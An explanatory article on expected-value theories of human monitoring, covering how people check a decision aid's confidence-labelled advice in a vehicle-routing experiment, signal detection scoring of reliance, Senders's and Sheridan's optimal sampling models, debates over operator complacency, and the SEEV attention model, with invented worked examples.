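# Expected-value theories of monitoring and how closely people check automated advice

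## The operator, the aid and the decision to check

Expected-value theories of monitoring, which come from psychology and engineering, hold that people supervising machines look at information in proportion to its expected value for the task. The theories can be applied to decision aids, which are programs that recommend a course of action and leave the choice to a person. If an aid gives a confidence level with each recommendation, the theories predict that people will check low-confidence advice closely and high-confidence advice lightly.

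*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes a laboratory task involving such a choice, in which 131 undergraduates sent uninhabited vehicles (air, land or water craft with nobody on board) to search areas on a map. In each mission, an aid called the Recommender proposed one of two vehicles as Plan A and left the other as Plan B. The operator had 25 seconds to choose between them.

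The screen shows everything the operator needs to judge the advice. Each vehicle has a travel time, a score for how easily outsiders could discover it, and a fuel consumption, and lower is better for all three. A panel gives the weight of each quality for the mission, for instance 80%, 10% and 10%. Symbols on the map stand for environmental factors such as rain. A symbol changes one of a vehicle's numbers if it is on that vehicle's path and otherwise has no effect.

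In an invented mission, travel time carries 80% of the weight. The aerial vehicle shows a time of 12 and the ground vehicle 14, but a rain symbol on the aerial vehicle's path adds 5, which makes the ground vehicle the better choice. If the Recommender leaves out the rain, it lists the aerial vehicle as Plan A. To find the mistake, an operator has to compare the map with the numbers before clicking on Plan A. The Recommender's errors in the experiment likewise came from leaving out a relevant factor, getting the size of its effect wrong, or both.

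Checking the Recommender's advice had some value, but it took time. During practice missions without the aid, the students chose the right vehicle a little over 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the Recommender. A correct choice took them about 14 of their 25 seconds.

### Why nobody can inspect everything

The vehicle task is a small example of supervisory control, in which a computer works the machinery and a person gives it instructions, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Diagnosis and intervention depend on somebody noticing the problem, so a lapse in monitoring can prevent both.

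Automation tends to give one person more to watch. Cook and Smallman, in *Human-centered command and control*, expect the people who now monitor individual vehicles and sensors to supervise several missions at once. According to Bainbridge (1983) in *Ironies of Automation*, the classic approach to industrial automation also leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

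An experiment on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule illustrates the shortage of attention, since time spent on one reading left less for the others. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave engineering students five subsystems to supervise, with an aid that diagnosed faults for most of them. Each important reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then remained visible for ten seconds. To confirm a diagnosis, a student had to open between two and four readings, and for the most complex faults also had to try out interventions. Meanwhile, the student had to record a carbon dioxide value every minute and click on a communications icon that appeared about twice a minute.

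In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated task, occurs when manual tasks compete with that task for the operator's attention. An aid is also meant to save effort, and an operator who reworks every recommendation from scratch saves none.

### Reliability, confidence and transparency

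Operators have to choose what to inspect, so what they know about the aid beforehand matters. Reliability is the share of cases in which the aid's advice is right. It is measured over many cases, so it does not change from one mission to the next. The Recommender's reliability was 75%, and the students were told in training that it was "only reasonably reliable".

Automation confidence is the aid's stated estimate of how likely its advice is to be right in a given case. About half of the students saw this estimate next to each recommendation, as either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and learned in training that the labels stood for 90% and 60%. The two labels came up equally often, so in every 100 missions the advice was right in 45 of the 50 high-confidence cases and 30 of the 50 low-confidence cases, for an overall reliability of 75%. An operator who knows only the overall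 reliability has to treat all 100 missions alike, while one who sees the labels can tell that 20 of the 25 errors are in the low-confidence half.

The experimenters made sure that those statements were accurate. An aid in the field may lack information, and then both its advice and its stated confidence can be wrong. Stated confidence also differs from a warning about the surroundings. A note that fog may affect a vehicle's speed in some unknown way concerns one input to the calculation and doesn't give the probability that the final recommendation is right.

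Transparency is displayed information about how the aid reached its advice and the outcomes it predicts. A common scheme in military research, the Situation-Awareness Agent-Based Transparency model, sorts this information into the aid's goals, its reasoning and its projected outcomes. In the vehicle task, the low-transparency display showed little more than how heavily the Recommender weighted each quality. The high-transparency display added a verdict on which vehicle was better on each quality and bar graphs of how the Recommender had arrived at its scores. Symbols above each bar showed the factors that went into it. In the invented mission above, an operator could find the error by noticing that the rain symbol was on the map but not on the graph.

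However, finding a mistake did not necessarily mean the advice was wrong. In a tenth of the missions with correct advice, Tatasciore and colleagues planted errors too small to change which vehicle was better, so that students could not simply reject Plan A whenever something looked wrong. Transparency gave students information for checking the advice, but they still had to work through it. The confidence label showed how likely an error was, but not where it might be.

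### Scoring what people do with advice

Reliance means acting on the aid's advice, whether or not one has checked it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned aboard the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew failed to intervene and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Experiments on decision aids apply the terms to single decisions, where misuse means accepting incorrect advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice.

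Researchers score a series of decisions using signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how inclined they are to give one answer. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct advice that the person accepts. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of incorrect advice that the person accepts. The correct rejection rate, the share of incorrect advice that the person rejects, is 1 − F.

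Two measures combine these rates. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.8 becomes about 0.84). It is higher when a person is better at telling correct from incorrect advice. Response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is negative when a person leans towards accepting advice and positive when they lean towards rejecting it.

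The counts below are invented. Four operators each receive 100 recommendations, of which 75 are correct and 25 incorrect.

| Operator | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice rejected | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 69 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 1.66 | −0.58 |
| Tom | 60 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Ruth | 69 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 2.25 | −0.28 |
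| Max | 45 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 0.29 |

Ines and Tom are about equally good at telling correct advice from incorrect, but Ines leans more towards agreeing with the aid. She has ten cases of misuse and six of disuse, while Tom has five of misuse and fifteen of disuse. Ines makes more correct decisions overall, 84 to 80, because a moderate leaning towards agreement works better when the aid is right three times in four. Only Ruth shows a real gain in sensitivity, since she matches Ines on correct advice and Tom on incorrect advice.

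The measures can't be calculated when a rate is 0 or 1, because z has no finite value there. A common correction, which Tatasciore and colleagues also used, replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases behind the rate. But when there are more correct cases than incorrect ones, this correction gives a positive d′ to an operator who accepts every recommendation and so doesn't distinguish between them. An operator who accepted all 100 recommendations would have a d′ of 0.42.

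### Accepting, rejecting and checking

None of these scores shows whether a person checked. Checking, or verification, means inspecting the underlying information to find out whether a piece of advice is right. Suppose that Max, in the table's last row, has an aid that states its confidence as the Recommender did. He accepts every "highly confident" recommendation and rejects every "somewhat confident" one without ever looking at the map. His d′ of 1.09 comes entirely from the labels, which give some information about where the errors are. Within either half of the missions, he does not distinguish correct from incorrect advice. He gets 65 missions right, ten fewer than he would by accepting every recommendation.

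Real pilots have reported a policy similar to Max's. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots' decisions about in-flight icing and found that a common strategy was to always disagree with low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. That policy made more sense for the pilots than for Max, because their aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time.

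People also do the opposite, checking the advice and then following it even though it is wrong. In the life-support simulation, the aid diagnosed eighteen faults correctly and then, without notice, got one wrong. Of the 42 students working with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, although their training had warned them to check. In the comparison group without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly.

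Manzey and colleagues had better evidence of what had happened than most experimenters, because the computer logged every reading that a student opened. They measured checking as the share of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis that the student had opened. Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened them all and still sent the wrong repair order. They may have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid over the data, or they may have looked at the numbers without taking them in, which the researchers call "looking but not seeing". The log alone does not show which happened, but it does show that people who accept wrong advice have not always failed to look.

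### The claim about expected value

Tatasciore and colleagues draw on two bodies of theory to explain why a confidence label would change how closely someone checks automated advice. Theories of supervisory monitoring, from John Senders and Neville Moray among others, began with people watching systems that mostly run themselves. They concern how often an operator should look at each source of information. Theories of attentional control, including the SEEV model of Christopher Wickens and colleagues, predict where among several displays a person will look. "Attentional control" here means whatever steers a person's gaze and attention among displays; an unrelated theory about anxiety and attention has a similar name.

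Both hold that people seek out information they believe to be worth having. The expected value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the person looks first, not counting the time and effort of looking. In the vehicle task, looking at the map helps only when it changes the operator's choice for the better. When the advice is 90% likely to be right, the map will mostly confirm what the operator was about to do. When the advice is 60% likely to be right, the map will show a reason to switch far more often. The data are equally easy to read in both cases, but they are worth more at 60%, so the operator should be more likely to look at them and should read them more carefully.

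In this account, operators decide whether to check based on the value they perceive. People distort probabilities in well-documented ways, and a word like "somewhat" can be misread even after training. An operator who takes "somewhat confident" to mean "probably fine" has little reason to look further.

The theories propose that a low-confidence label prompts people to check the data. A rival explanation is that people use the label in place of the data, as Max does when he takes it as his answer. Either way, they accept less low-confidence advice, so the hit rate falls and the correct rejection rate rises. A record of which plan people chose is therefore not enough to tell whether they checked.

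## How often to look: models of optimal sampling

The models of monitoring grew out of research on aircraft cockpits. In *Eye Movements of Aircraft Pilots during Instrument-Landing Approaches*, Fitts, Jones and Milton (1950) studied where 40 pilots looked as they landed. The researchers interpreted frequent looks at an instrument as a sign that it was important, and long looks as a sign that it was hard to read. But they had no record of what the instruments showed. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that Neville Moray later suggested the pilots may have looked most at the instruments whose pointers moved fastest, whatever their importance.

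John Senders, who worked on the same question, disliked the lack of mathematics in the pilot studies. He wanted to use an instrument's behavior to calculate how often a person has to look at it.

### Senders: two looks per cycle

The path of a moving pointer is a sum of regular swings, some slow and some quick. Its bandwidth, W, is the frequency of the quickest swing in hertz (cycles per second). According to the sampling theorem, a result from communication engineering, someone who takes readings at regular intervals needs at least 2W readings a second to reconstruct the whole path. With fewer, they can miss the pointer swinging out and back between two readings.

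Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom Systems*, applied the theorem to an ideal observer of an instrument panel. He also worked out how long each look would last, in a passage that Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) reprint in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*. The information in a look depends on A, the typical size of the pointer's movements, and on E, the error that the observer can tolerate. Experiments had found that people react more slowly when a stimulus carries more information, so Senders assumed that looks lengthen in the same way. For one instrument:

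- looks per second = 2W
- information per look, in bits = log₂(A/E)
- length of a look, in seconds: D = K log₂(A/E) + C
- share of the observer's time = 2W × D

K is the time it takes to absorb one bit, and C is the fixed time it takes to move the eyes and make the shortest possible fixation.

Suppose K is 0.05 seconds, C is 0.15 seconds, and the observer can tolerate an error one eighth the size of the typical movement. Each look yields three bits and lasts 0.3 seconds. A fast dial with a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz needs about one look a second and takes up 29% of the observer's time. A slow dial with a bandwidth of 0.03 Hz needs one look every 17 seconds and takes up less than 2%. If the observer must read the slow dial eight times more precisely, each look yields six bits and lasts 0.45 seconds, but the dial still takes up less than 3% of the time.

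The shares for all the dials add up to the observer's workload. A designer can use the total to judge whether a panel has room for another instrument, because nobody can keep up with a total above 1. The calculation doesn't include importance, so a dial that warns of an engine fire gets as many looks as a cabin temperature dial with the same bandwidth.

Senders called the idea that people look at dials at fixed intervals "a simple and unrealistic model of human behaviour" (quoted in Eisma, 2021, *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*). With several dials, the fixed schedules would also soon clash. He therefore proposed a second model, in which the dial for each look is chosen at random, with a probability equal to that dial's share of the total bandwidth. For dials of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz, the probabilities are about 7%, 13%, 27% and 53%. Two looks in a row at the same dial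 appear to an experimenter as one long look, so the model predicts that fast dials will seem to receive longer looks, even if every look takes the same time.

### Letting the last reading decide

In both models, what the observer sees has no effect on when the observer looks again. Senders illustrated the problem with an adult trying to read on a lawn while an infant crawls near a swimming pool. The adult will look up sooner if the child was close to the edge at the last look, or heading towards it. An active child also needs more looks than a sleepy one.

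He also put this idea into formulas. If a look finds the pointer at position y, the best guess of its position τ seconds later is ρ(τ) × y, and the standard deviation of that guess is σ√(1 − ρ(τ)²). σ is the standard deviation of the pointer's position over the long run, and ρ(τ) is the correlation between two positions τ seconds apart. For a signal that mixes all frequencies up to W equally, ρ(τ) = sin(2πWτ)/(2πWτ). Immediately after a look, ρ is 1 and the observer knows exactly where the pointer is. When ρ reaches zero, the old reading no longer helps. At each moment the observer can use the guess and its standard deviation to calculate the probability that the pointer is past a limit.

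One policy is to look again once that probability reaches a threshold. The table shows this policy with a 10% threshold for the fast and slow dials from the earlier example, with σ and the limit both set at 100 degrees.

| Dial | Next look if last seen at 70 degrees | Next look if last seen at 0 degrees | Interval under the 2W rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (0.48 Hz) | 0.15 s | 0.53 s | 1.04 s |
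| Slow (0.03 Hz) | 2.3 s | 8.5 s | 16.7 s |

Bandwidth still matters, since the fast dial needs sixteen times as many looks as the slow one in every column. But for either dial, the wait before the next look is less than a third as long when the pointer is near its limit as when it is at rest in the middle.

This policy suits most operators' work. They rarely need to reconstruct a pointer's whole path, because their job is to notice when it goes out of bounds, which Senders and colleagues call check-reading. The people in Senders's first experiment were also check-reading, so the 2W rule, which is for reconstructing a signal, did not strictly apply to their task. Senders and colleagues explained that the rule had worked there because all the signals had equal power and equal limits. If the limits had differed, looks would not have been proportional to bandwidth.

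Senders and colleagues noted that the cost of a look and the cost of failing to notice an out-of-bounds pointer together determine the threshold for looking. If a look costs 1 unit and a miss costs 10, a look becomes worthwhile when the probability that the pointer is out of bounds passes 10%. If a miss costs 50, the threshold drops to 2%. An observer who last saw the slow dial's pointer at zero should then look again after 4.7 seconds instead of 8.5. The observer may therefore need to check one dial more often than another with the same bandwidth.

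### Carbonell and Sheridan: the cost of neglect and the cost of looking

A threshold for each dial does not determine which one an observer should check first when two pass their thresholds together. Jaime Carbonell's *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling* (1966) treats the instruments as a queue, because the eyes can be in only one place and each look at one instrument postpones a look at all the others. As Eisma and colleagues summarise the model, the risk of neglecting an instrument is the probability that it has passed its limit, multiplied by the loss if it has. This risk grows between looks at the instrument and returns to zero with each look. The best policy is always to look at the instrument with the highest risk.

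For example, suppose the probability that an aircraft's speed is out of bounds grows by 2 percentage points for every second without a look, and that the loss if it is out of bounds is 10 units. For altitude, the probability grows by half a point a second and the loss is 60 units. After two seconds without a look at either instrument, the speed is four times as likely to be out of bounds, at 4% against 1%. But the expected loss is 0.6 units for altitude and only 0.4 for speed, so the pilot should look at the altimeter first. In this model, how often pilots look at an instrument depends partly on its importance, as Fitts and his colleagues had assumed.

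Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, tested the queueing model on three pilots in a flight simulator, using electrodes to record their eye movements. They compared the percentage of looks each instrument received with the percentages from a computer simulation of the model, and did the same for a model built on the 2W rule. The sample was small. Eisma and colleagues report that the queueing model has received little attention since.

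Carbonell's observer is always looking at one instrument or another, so the only drawback of a look is that it neglects the others. Thomas Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) adds a cost for looking itself. In his model, knowledge of a system becomes less useful as it ages, and the supervisor should choose the interval between looks that maximises the expected gain minus the cost of sampling. The rule applies the expected value of information, net of that cost, to a decision the supervisor makes repeatedly.

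An invented example shows how the rule works. An automatic controller runs a pump and fails about once every 100 hours. A failure does $10 of damage a second until the supervisor notices it. Each look takes the supervisor away from 5 cents' worth of other work. If looks are T seconds apart, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average.

| Seconds between looks | Cost of looking, per hour | Expected damage, per hour | Total per hour |
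|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $6.00 | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| 60 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| 90 | $2.00 | $4.50 | $6.50 |
| 120 | $1.50 | $6.00 | $7.50 |

The best interval between looks is √(2c/a), where c is the cost of a look and a is the failure rate multiplied by the damage per second. Here it is 60 seconds. Because of the square root, a controller that fails a quarter as often needs half as many looks, whereas under the 2W rule a dial with a quarter of the bandwidth needs a quarter as many. At least in this example, including the cost of looking narrows the gap between the sources that need the most and the fewest looks.

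According to Eisma and colleagues, nobody had tested Sheridan's model with eye tracking by 2018. Most of the evidence on human sampling comes from experiments designed around bandwidth.

### The dial experiments

In Senders's first experiment, five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day on 30 days. Each pointer followed a sum of many sine waves, which made its movements look random, and the dials' bandwidths were 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz. The students pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed its limit, and a film camera recorded samples of their eye movements. They looked at a dial with bandwidth W an average of 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, slightly more often than the 2W rule requires. The correlation between bandwidth and looks was 0.98.

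Senders then gave five high-school students six dials, with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz, in four similar experiments reported in his doctoral thesis, *Visual Sampling Processes* (1983). Looks per second again rose almost linearly with bandwidth (W), but much less steeply, at 0.18 + 0.61W. The students looked at the slowest dial about 0.20 times a second, when 0.06 would have been enough under the 2W rule, and at the fastest 0.47 times a second instead of 0.96.

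Senders thought that the students might have been overloaded, or might have forgotten what the slow dials showed and gone back to them. They might also have read each pointer's speed as well as its position, in which case W looks a second are enough. But as Eisma and colleagues point out, reading the speed can't explain why the results with four dials and with six differed so much. Overload doesn't easily explain the difference either, because the bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in both experiments. By Senders's formula, the six dials therefore demanded no more attention than the four, provided that each look took the same time. If the six-dial task was harder, the extra difficulty probably came from something the formula leaves out, such as having to remember six readings.

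Eisma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students. Their eye tracker took 2,000 readings a second, compared with 12 frames a second for Senders's camera. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line. The researchers also knew every pointer's position at every moment, which Senders had not recorded alongside the eye movements.

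The students looked at a dial 0.20 + 0.64W times a second, which is almost exactly the line Senders had found. Looks at fast dials also lasted longer, as the random model predicts. The average look lasted 0.38 + 0.43W seconds, or about 0.39 seconds for the slowest dial and 0.59 for the fastest. With looks of that length, following the 2W rule on all six dials would have taken about 125% of the students' time.

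The Delft experiment did not repeat the four-dial task, where people had come closest to the 2W rule. Fleetwood's doctoral thesis (2005) had reported three experiments, each with four dials and five people. How long people looked depended on bandwidth, the points they earned for noticing a crossing, and how long they had to wait to see a dial. These results suggest that the value of information and the time needed to get it affect looking, though Eisma and colleagues found it unclear how far Fleetwood had reproduced Senders's findings.

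The Delft recordings showed that people do not look at fixed intervals. Students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away. Movement also attracted them. When the pointer on a slow dial happened to move quickly, it drew about as many looks as a pointer on a fast dial.

This partly agrees with the swimming pool story. The adult on the lawn remembers the last look and predicts what the child will do next, while the Delft students could probably see movement out of the corner of their eye. In a pilot test with larger dials, one participant managed the task while looking only at the centre of the screen. Senders had believed that people needed about ten hours of practice before their looking settled into a pattern, but the Delft students divided their looks by bandwidth in the first 15 seconds of the videos, after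 20 seconds of practice with a single dial. Over the seven videos, the slope of the line rose only from 0.61 to 0.68. The students seem to have relied much more on what they could see at the time than on anything they had learned about each dial.

The result is therefore weaker evidence for expected-value theories than it appears. In this task, a fast-moving pointer was often worth looking at, so someone who reacted only to movement would behave much like someone who weighed the value of each look. People also looked at fast pointers that were moving away from the line, which is easier to explain by movement attracting attention than by the value of the information.

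The position of the dials also mattered. The slope was 1.00 with the fast dials in the middle of the screen, but only 0.44 in the arrangement that required the most eye movement, which had fast dials in two of the corners. From the first arrangement to the second, students' looks at the fastest dial fell from 0.55 to 0.43 per second, and their looks at the slowest dial rose from 0.13 to 0.25. Eisma and colleagues conclude that effort discourages looking. However, the slope did not fall steadily as the calculated effort rose, and people tended to look at the middle of the screen anyway, so habit may account for part of the effect. The SEEV model includes terms for both effort and salience, meaning how much something stands out.

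### Complacent compared with what?

The Delft students had no other task, yet they pressed the space bar within half a second of only about half the crossings, and of just 31% on the slowest dial. Students who looked at the right dial at the right time did better, and Eisma reports a correlation of 0.78 between looking and detection. An investigator might well have called power station operators complacent for the same performance.

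Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to that kind of verdict in *Attention and Complacency*. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals. They argued that complacency means looking too seldom, which nobody can judge without knowing the optimal sampling rate, or how often an operator ought to look. Moray continued the argument in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003). In his terms, a complacent operator monitors less than is optimal, a sceptical operator monitors more, and a eutactic operator monitors exactly the optimal amount.

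A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency, because even an optimal monitor misses some failures. Suppose the pump in the earlier example also develops brief faults, which clear after 15 seconds and do too little damage to justify extra looks. A supervisor who looks once a minute, as Sheridan's rule requires, will miss three out of four of them. An observer with several instruments can also miss something on one while correctly attending to another.

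A supervisor should look less often at a controller that fails less often, so looking less at a reliable system does not by itself show complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to measure how often people look and compare the result with a calculated optimum.

Such an optimum may be hard to calculate outside the laboratory. Wortelen, Feuerstack and Behrendt, in *Modeling Monitoring Behavior for HMI Designs is Easy with the Right Tool*, observe that nearly all models of optimal monitoring require the probability of events at each source of information, and the value of noticing them or the loss from missing them. Both were known in the dial experiments, because the researchers chose the signals and every crossing counted the same, but either is seldom known in real workplaces.

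Wortelen and colleagues describe an attempt to get the numbers these models need from experts. Four people with relevant experience studied three designs for a ship's chart display and marked between 18 and 47 sources of information. They ranked the sources by how often something new would appear, ranked their tasks by value, and rated how useful each source was for each task, rather than estimating probabilities. An algorithm then turned the rankings into numbers. The work took each person between 42 and 160 minutes, and one person produced a ranking that contradicted itself.

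Specialists' rankings of this kind can predict how people divide their attention. In earlier studies with realistic driving and flight simulators, the predictions correlated between 0.60 and 0.98 with the share of time people spent looking at each source. But a high correlation doesn't show that anyone looked often enough, because it would have been the same if everyone had spent half as much time on every source. The rankings also record what specialists believe about the task, and participants may share those beliefs whether or not the beliefs are right.

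Calculating the optimal number of looks per minute requires actual failure rates and costs, and small errors in them can change whether an operator is judged complacent or sceptical. Suppose the pump supervisor looks every 90 seconds. If the controller fails once in 100 hours, the best interval is 60 seconds and the supervisor is complacent. If it fails once in 400 hours, the best interval is 120 seconds and the same supervisor is sceptical. Telling those two rates apart would take a long record of failures. Even if the supervisor is complacent, the complacency costs only 50 cents an hour, as the table above shows, because costs change slowly around the optimum. Gross neglect is easier to establish because the operator would be looking far too rarely under any plausible set of figures.

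The choice of model can matter as much as the figures. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks, and its best monitoring strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. By that standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less well. In the pump example, however, a more reliable controller should be checked less often. Someone who watches reliable automation less closely could therefore be complacent under the first model and eutactic under the second.

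Moray and Inagaki's argument implies that, without an optimum, nobody can show that operators are either complacent or eutactic. Experimenters can instead judge monitoring by what a task logically requires. Manzey and colleagues did this in the life-support simulation by counting how many of the necessary readings each student opened, though the count doesn't show whether opening all of them was worth the time.

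An experimenter can also test whether people change how often they look in the direction the theory predicts, without knowing the ideal rate. If failures become more likely or more serious while looking stays equally easy, a person who looks according to expected value should look more. In the vehicle task, if a student checked low-confidence and high-confidence advice equally often, that would count against the theory.

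## Where to look: salience, effort, expectancy and value

It is hard to test whether people look more at information that is worth more, because other things also affect where they look, as movement and the layout of the dials did in the Delft experiment. The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues have been developing since 2001, allows for such influences. It predicts how people divide their gaze among the areas of a workspace, such as the instruments and windows of a cockpit, from the salience, effort, expectancy and value of each area.

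### The four terms

As Byrne and Kirlik (2004) explain in *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment*, expectancy and value depend on what a person knows about the task, and ideally they alone would guide where the person looks. Salience and effort interfere with this. A flashing light can draw a pilot's eyes to something unimportant, and a pilot may neglect an overhead panel because reading it means tilting the head back.

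Using the model requires assigning numbers to these terms. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, describe how they did this for a NASA program that simulates pilots at work. The program had previously used a table of probabilities for each phase of flight, which the modellers had drawn up with an experienced airline pilot. During landing, for example, the simulated captain had a 90% chance of looking through the left-front window. Such a table can reproduce known patterns of looking but can't predict new ones, so Gore and colleagues added SEEV to the program.

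Salience is how much an event stands out. The analyst rates it from 1, for a change that does not brighten anything, to 4, for something that flashes. A display with no alert has no salience. Effort is the work of moving the eyes and head to another area. The program divides the angle between the current area and the new one by 90 degrees, so an area 45 degrees away scores 0.5 and anything at 90 degrees or more scores 1.

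Expectancy is how often the person expects to find something new in an area, and modellers use bandwidth as a stand-in for it. A pilot flying a light plane through turbulence expects the horizon line on the attitude indicator to keep tilting, and watches it closely. In a controlled descent the altimeter falls at a constant rate, so its bandwidth in the model is zero even though the reading keeps changing. The analyst rates expectancy as none, low, moderate or high, which the program converts to 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1.

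Value is how important it is to notice an event, or how bad it would be to miss it, and it depends on what the person is trying to do. To calculate an area's value, the analyst multiplies the value of each task by the area's relevance to that task and adds up the results. In an example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has a value of 0.8, and maintaining speed and heading has a value of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The navigation display is relevant only to speed and heading, at 0.4, so its value is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

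Gore and colleagues then add the terms together:

P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(A) is the probability of attending to area A. The capital letters are the area's ratings for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and the small letters are the weights that set how much each term counts. Byrne and Kirlik give another version, in which expectancy and value multiply:

P(A) = sS − efEF + (exEX × vV)

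Carbonell's queueing model likewise multiplied a probability by a loss. If nothing ever happens in an area, the product is zero, however important the area is. In the additive version, people look at an important area even if nothing ever happens there.

### From ratings to shares of looking time

Suppose an operator flies a drone using a camera view, a map and a battery gauge. Avoiding obstacles has a task value of 0.7 and following the route has a value of 0.3. The camera view has high relevance to obstacles and low relevance to the route, the reverse is true of the map, and the battery gauge has low relevance to both. The operator's expectancy is high for the camera view, moderate for the map and low for the gauge.

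No alert is on, so salience is zero everywhere. For simplicity, effort is the distance from the camera view, which is 30 degrees for the map and 60 degrees for the gauge. Effort has a weight of 0.1, and the other terms each have a weight of 1. The three scores do not add up to 1 under either formula, so the last step is to divide each score by the total.

| Area | Expectancy | Value | Effort | Score if added | Share of time | Score if multiplied | Share of time |
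|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.80 | 50% | 0.80 | 69% |
| Map | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 1.17 | 33% | 0.32 | 28% |
| Battery gauge | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 17% | 0.04 | 4% |

Both formulas rank the areas in the same order, but the battery gauge gets four times as much of the operator's attention under addition as under multiplication. Multiplication leaves little for an area that rates low on both expectancy and value, because a third multiplied by a third is only a ninth. Effort also matters more under multiplication, where the gauge's share would be 9% instead of 4% if effort were left out.

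If the gauge starts to flash, its salience becomes 4, and the chance that the operator looks at it next rises to 61% under addition and 78% under multiplication. In the NASA program, an alert keeps this advantage until the simulated pilot has looked at and detected it.

### How well the model fits pilots' eye movements

Wickens and colleagues first tested the model on trained pilots in flight simulators. They left out salience and effort because they expected neither to affect experienced pilots much. Byrne and Kirlik summarise four experiments. Expectancy and value accounted for about 80% of the variance in where pilots looked in the two experiments that compared flying under air traffic control with choosing their own routes. They accounted for about 95% in the other two, one that varied the amount of traffic and one that added radio communications.

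Wickens, Goh and colleagues studied communications in *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*. Twelve pilots flew a realistic simulation in which they received information about traffic and flight settings by voice, on a display, or both. They also had to watch for aircraft outside and read messages back. The researchers took their model from an earlier experiment, which left them less room to adjust it to fit the new data. In *NT-SEEV* (2009), Wickens, Sebok and colleagues later compared the model's predictions with where pilots looked in a simulated Boeing 747 cockpit. The correlation was 0.85, which means the model accounted for about 72% of the variance.

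These are good fits, but the percentages make the test look harder than it is. The model has to predict how people divide their gaze, on average, among a few areas, some of which are obviously busier and more important than others. Almost any sensible set of ratings would put a pilot's main flight instruments near the top.

The layout of a cockpit also makes it hard to tell which term is responsible for a good fit. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, point out that in a modern airliner the readings that change fastest are mostly directly in front of each pilot. High expectancy therefore goes with low effort, and if pilots look at those readings often, either could be the reason.

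Another objection is that the modeller chooses the numbers. In the cockpit studies, the researchers ranked areas and tasks by priority and assigned the lowest whole numbers that kept the order, such as 1, 2 and 3. The formula then treats the top item as three times as important as the bottom one, although the ranking gives only their order. A modeller who can see the eye-movement data could also change a doubtful rating until the fit improved.

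Wickens and colleagues addressed the second problem well by carrying ratings over from an earlier experiment. On the first problem, Steelman-Allen (2011) reports in *Modeling the control of visual attention in complex workspaces* that a computational model built on SEEV predicted people's attention accurately with rough values chosen by the experimenter or a specialist. Gore and colleagues add that an analyst using SEEV has fewer chances to make mistakes than one using a table of probabilities, who has to revise the table every time the task changes. Rough ratings may therefore be good enough for comparing two cockpit layouts, but settling whether expectancy and value add or multiply requires a task in which both are known.

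### A dial experiment with known values

Byrne and Kirlik's report includes an experiment of this kind. Fifteen students watched four dials for an hour a day on five days and pressed a key whenever a pointer went out of range. The dials had the same bandwidths as those in Senders's first experiment. Depending on the dial, catching an alarm earned 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and a miss or false alarm lost the same number. Bars on the dials showed how many points each was worth.

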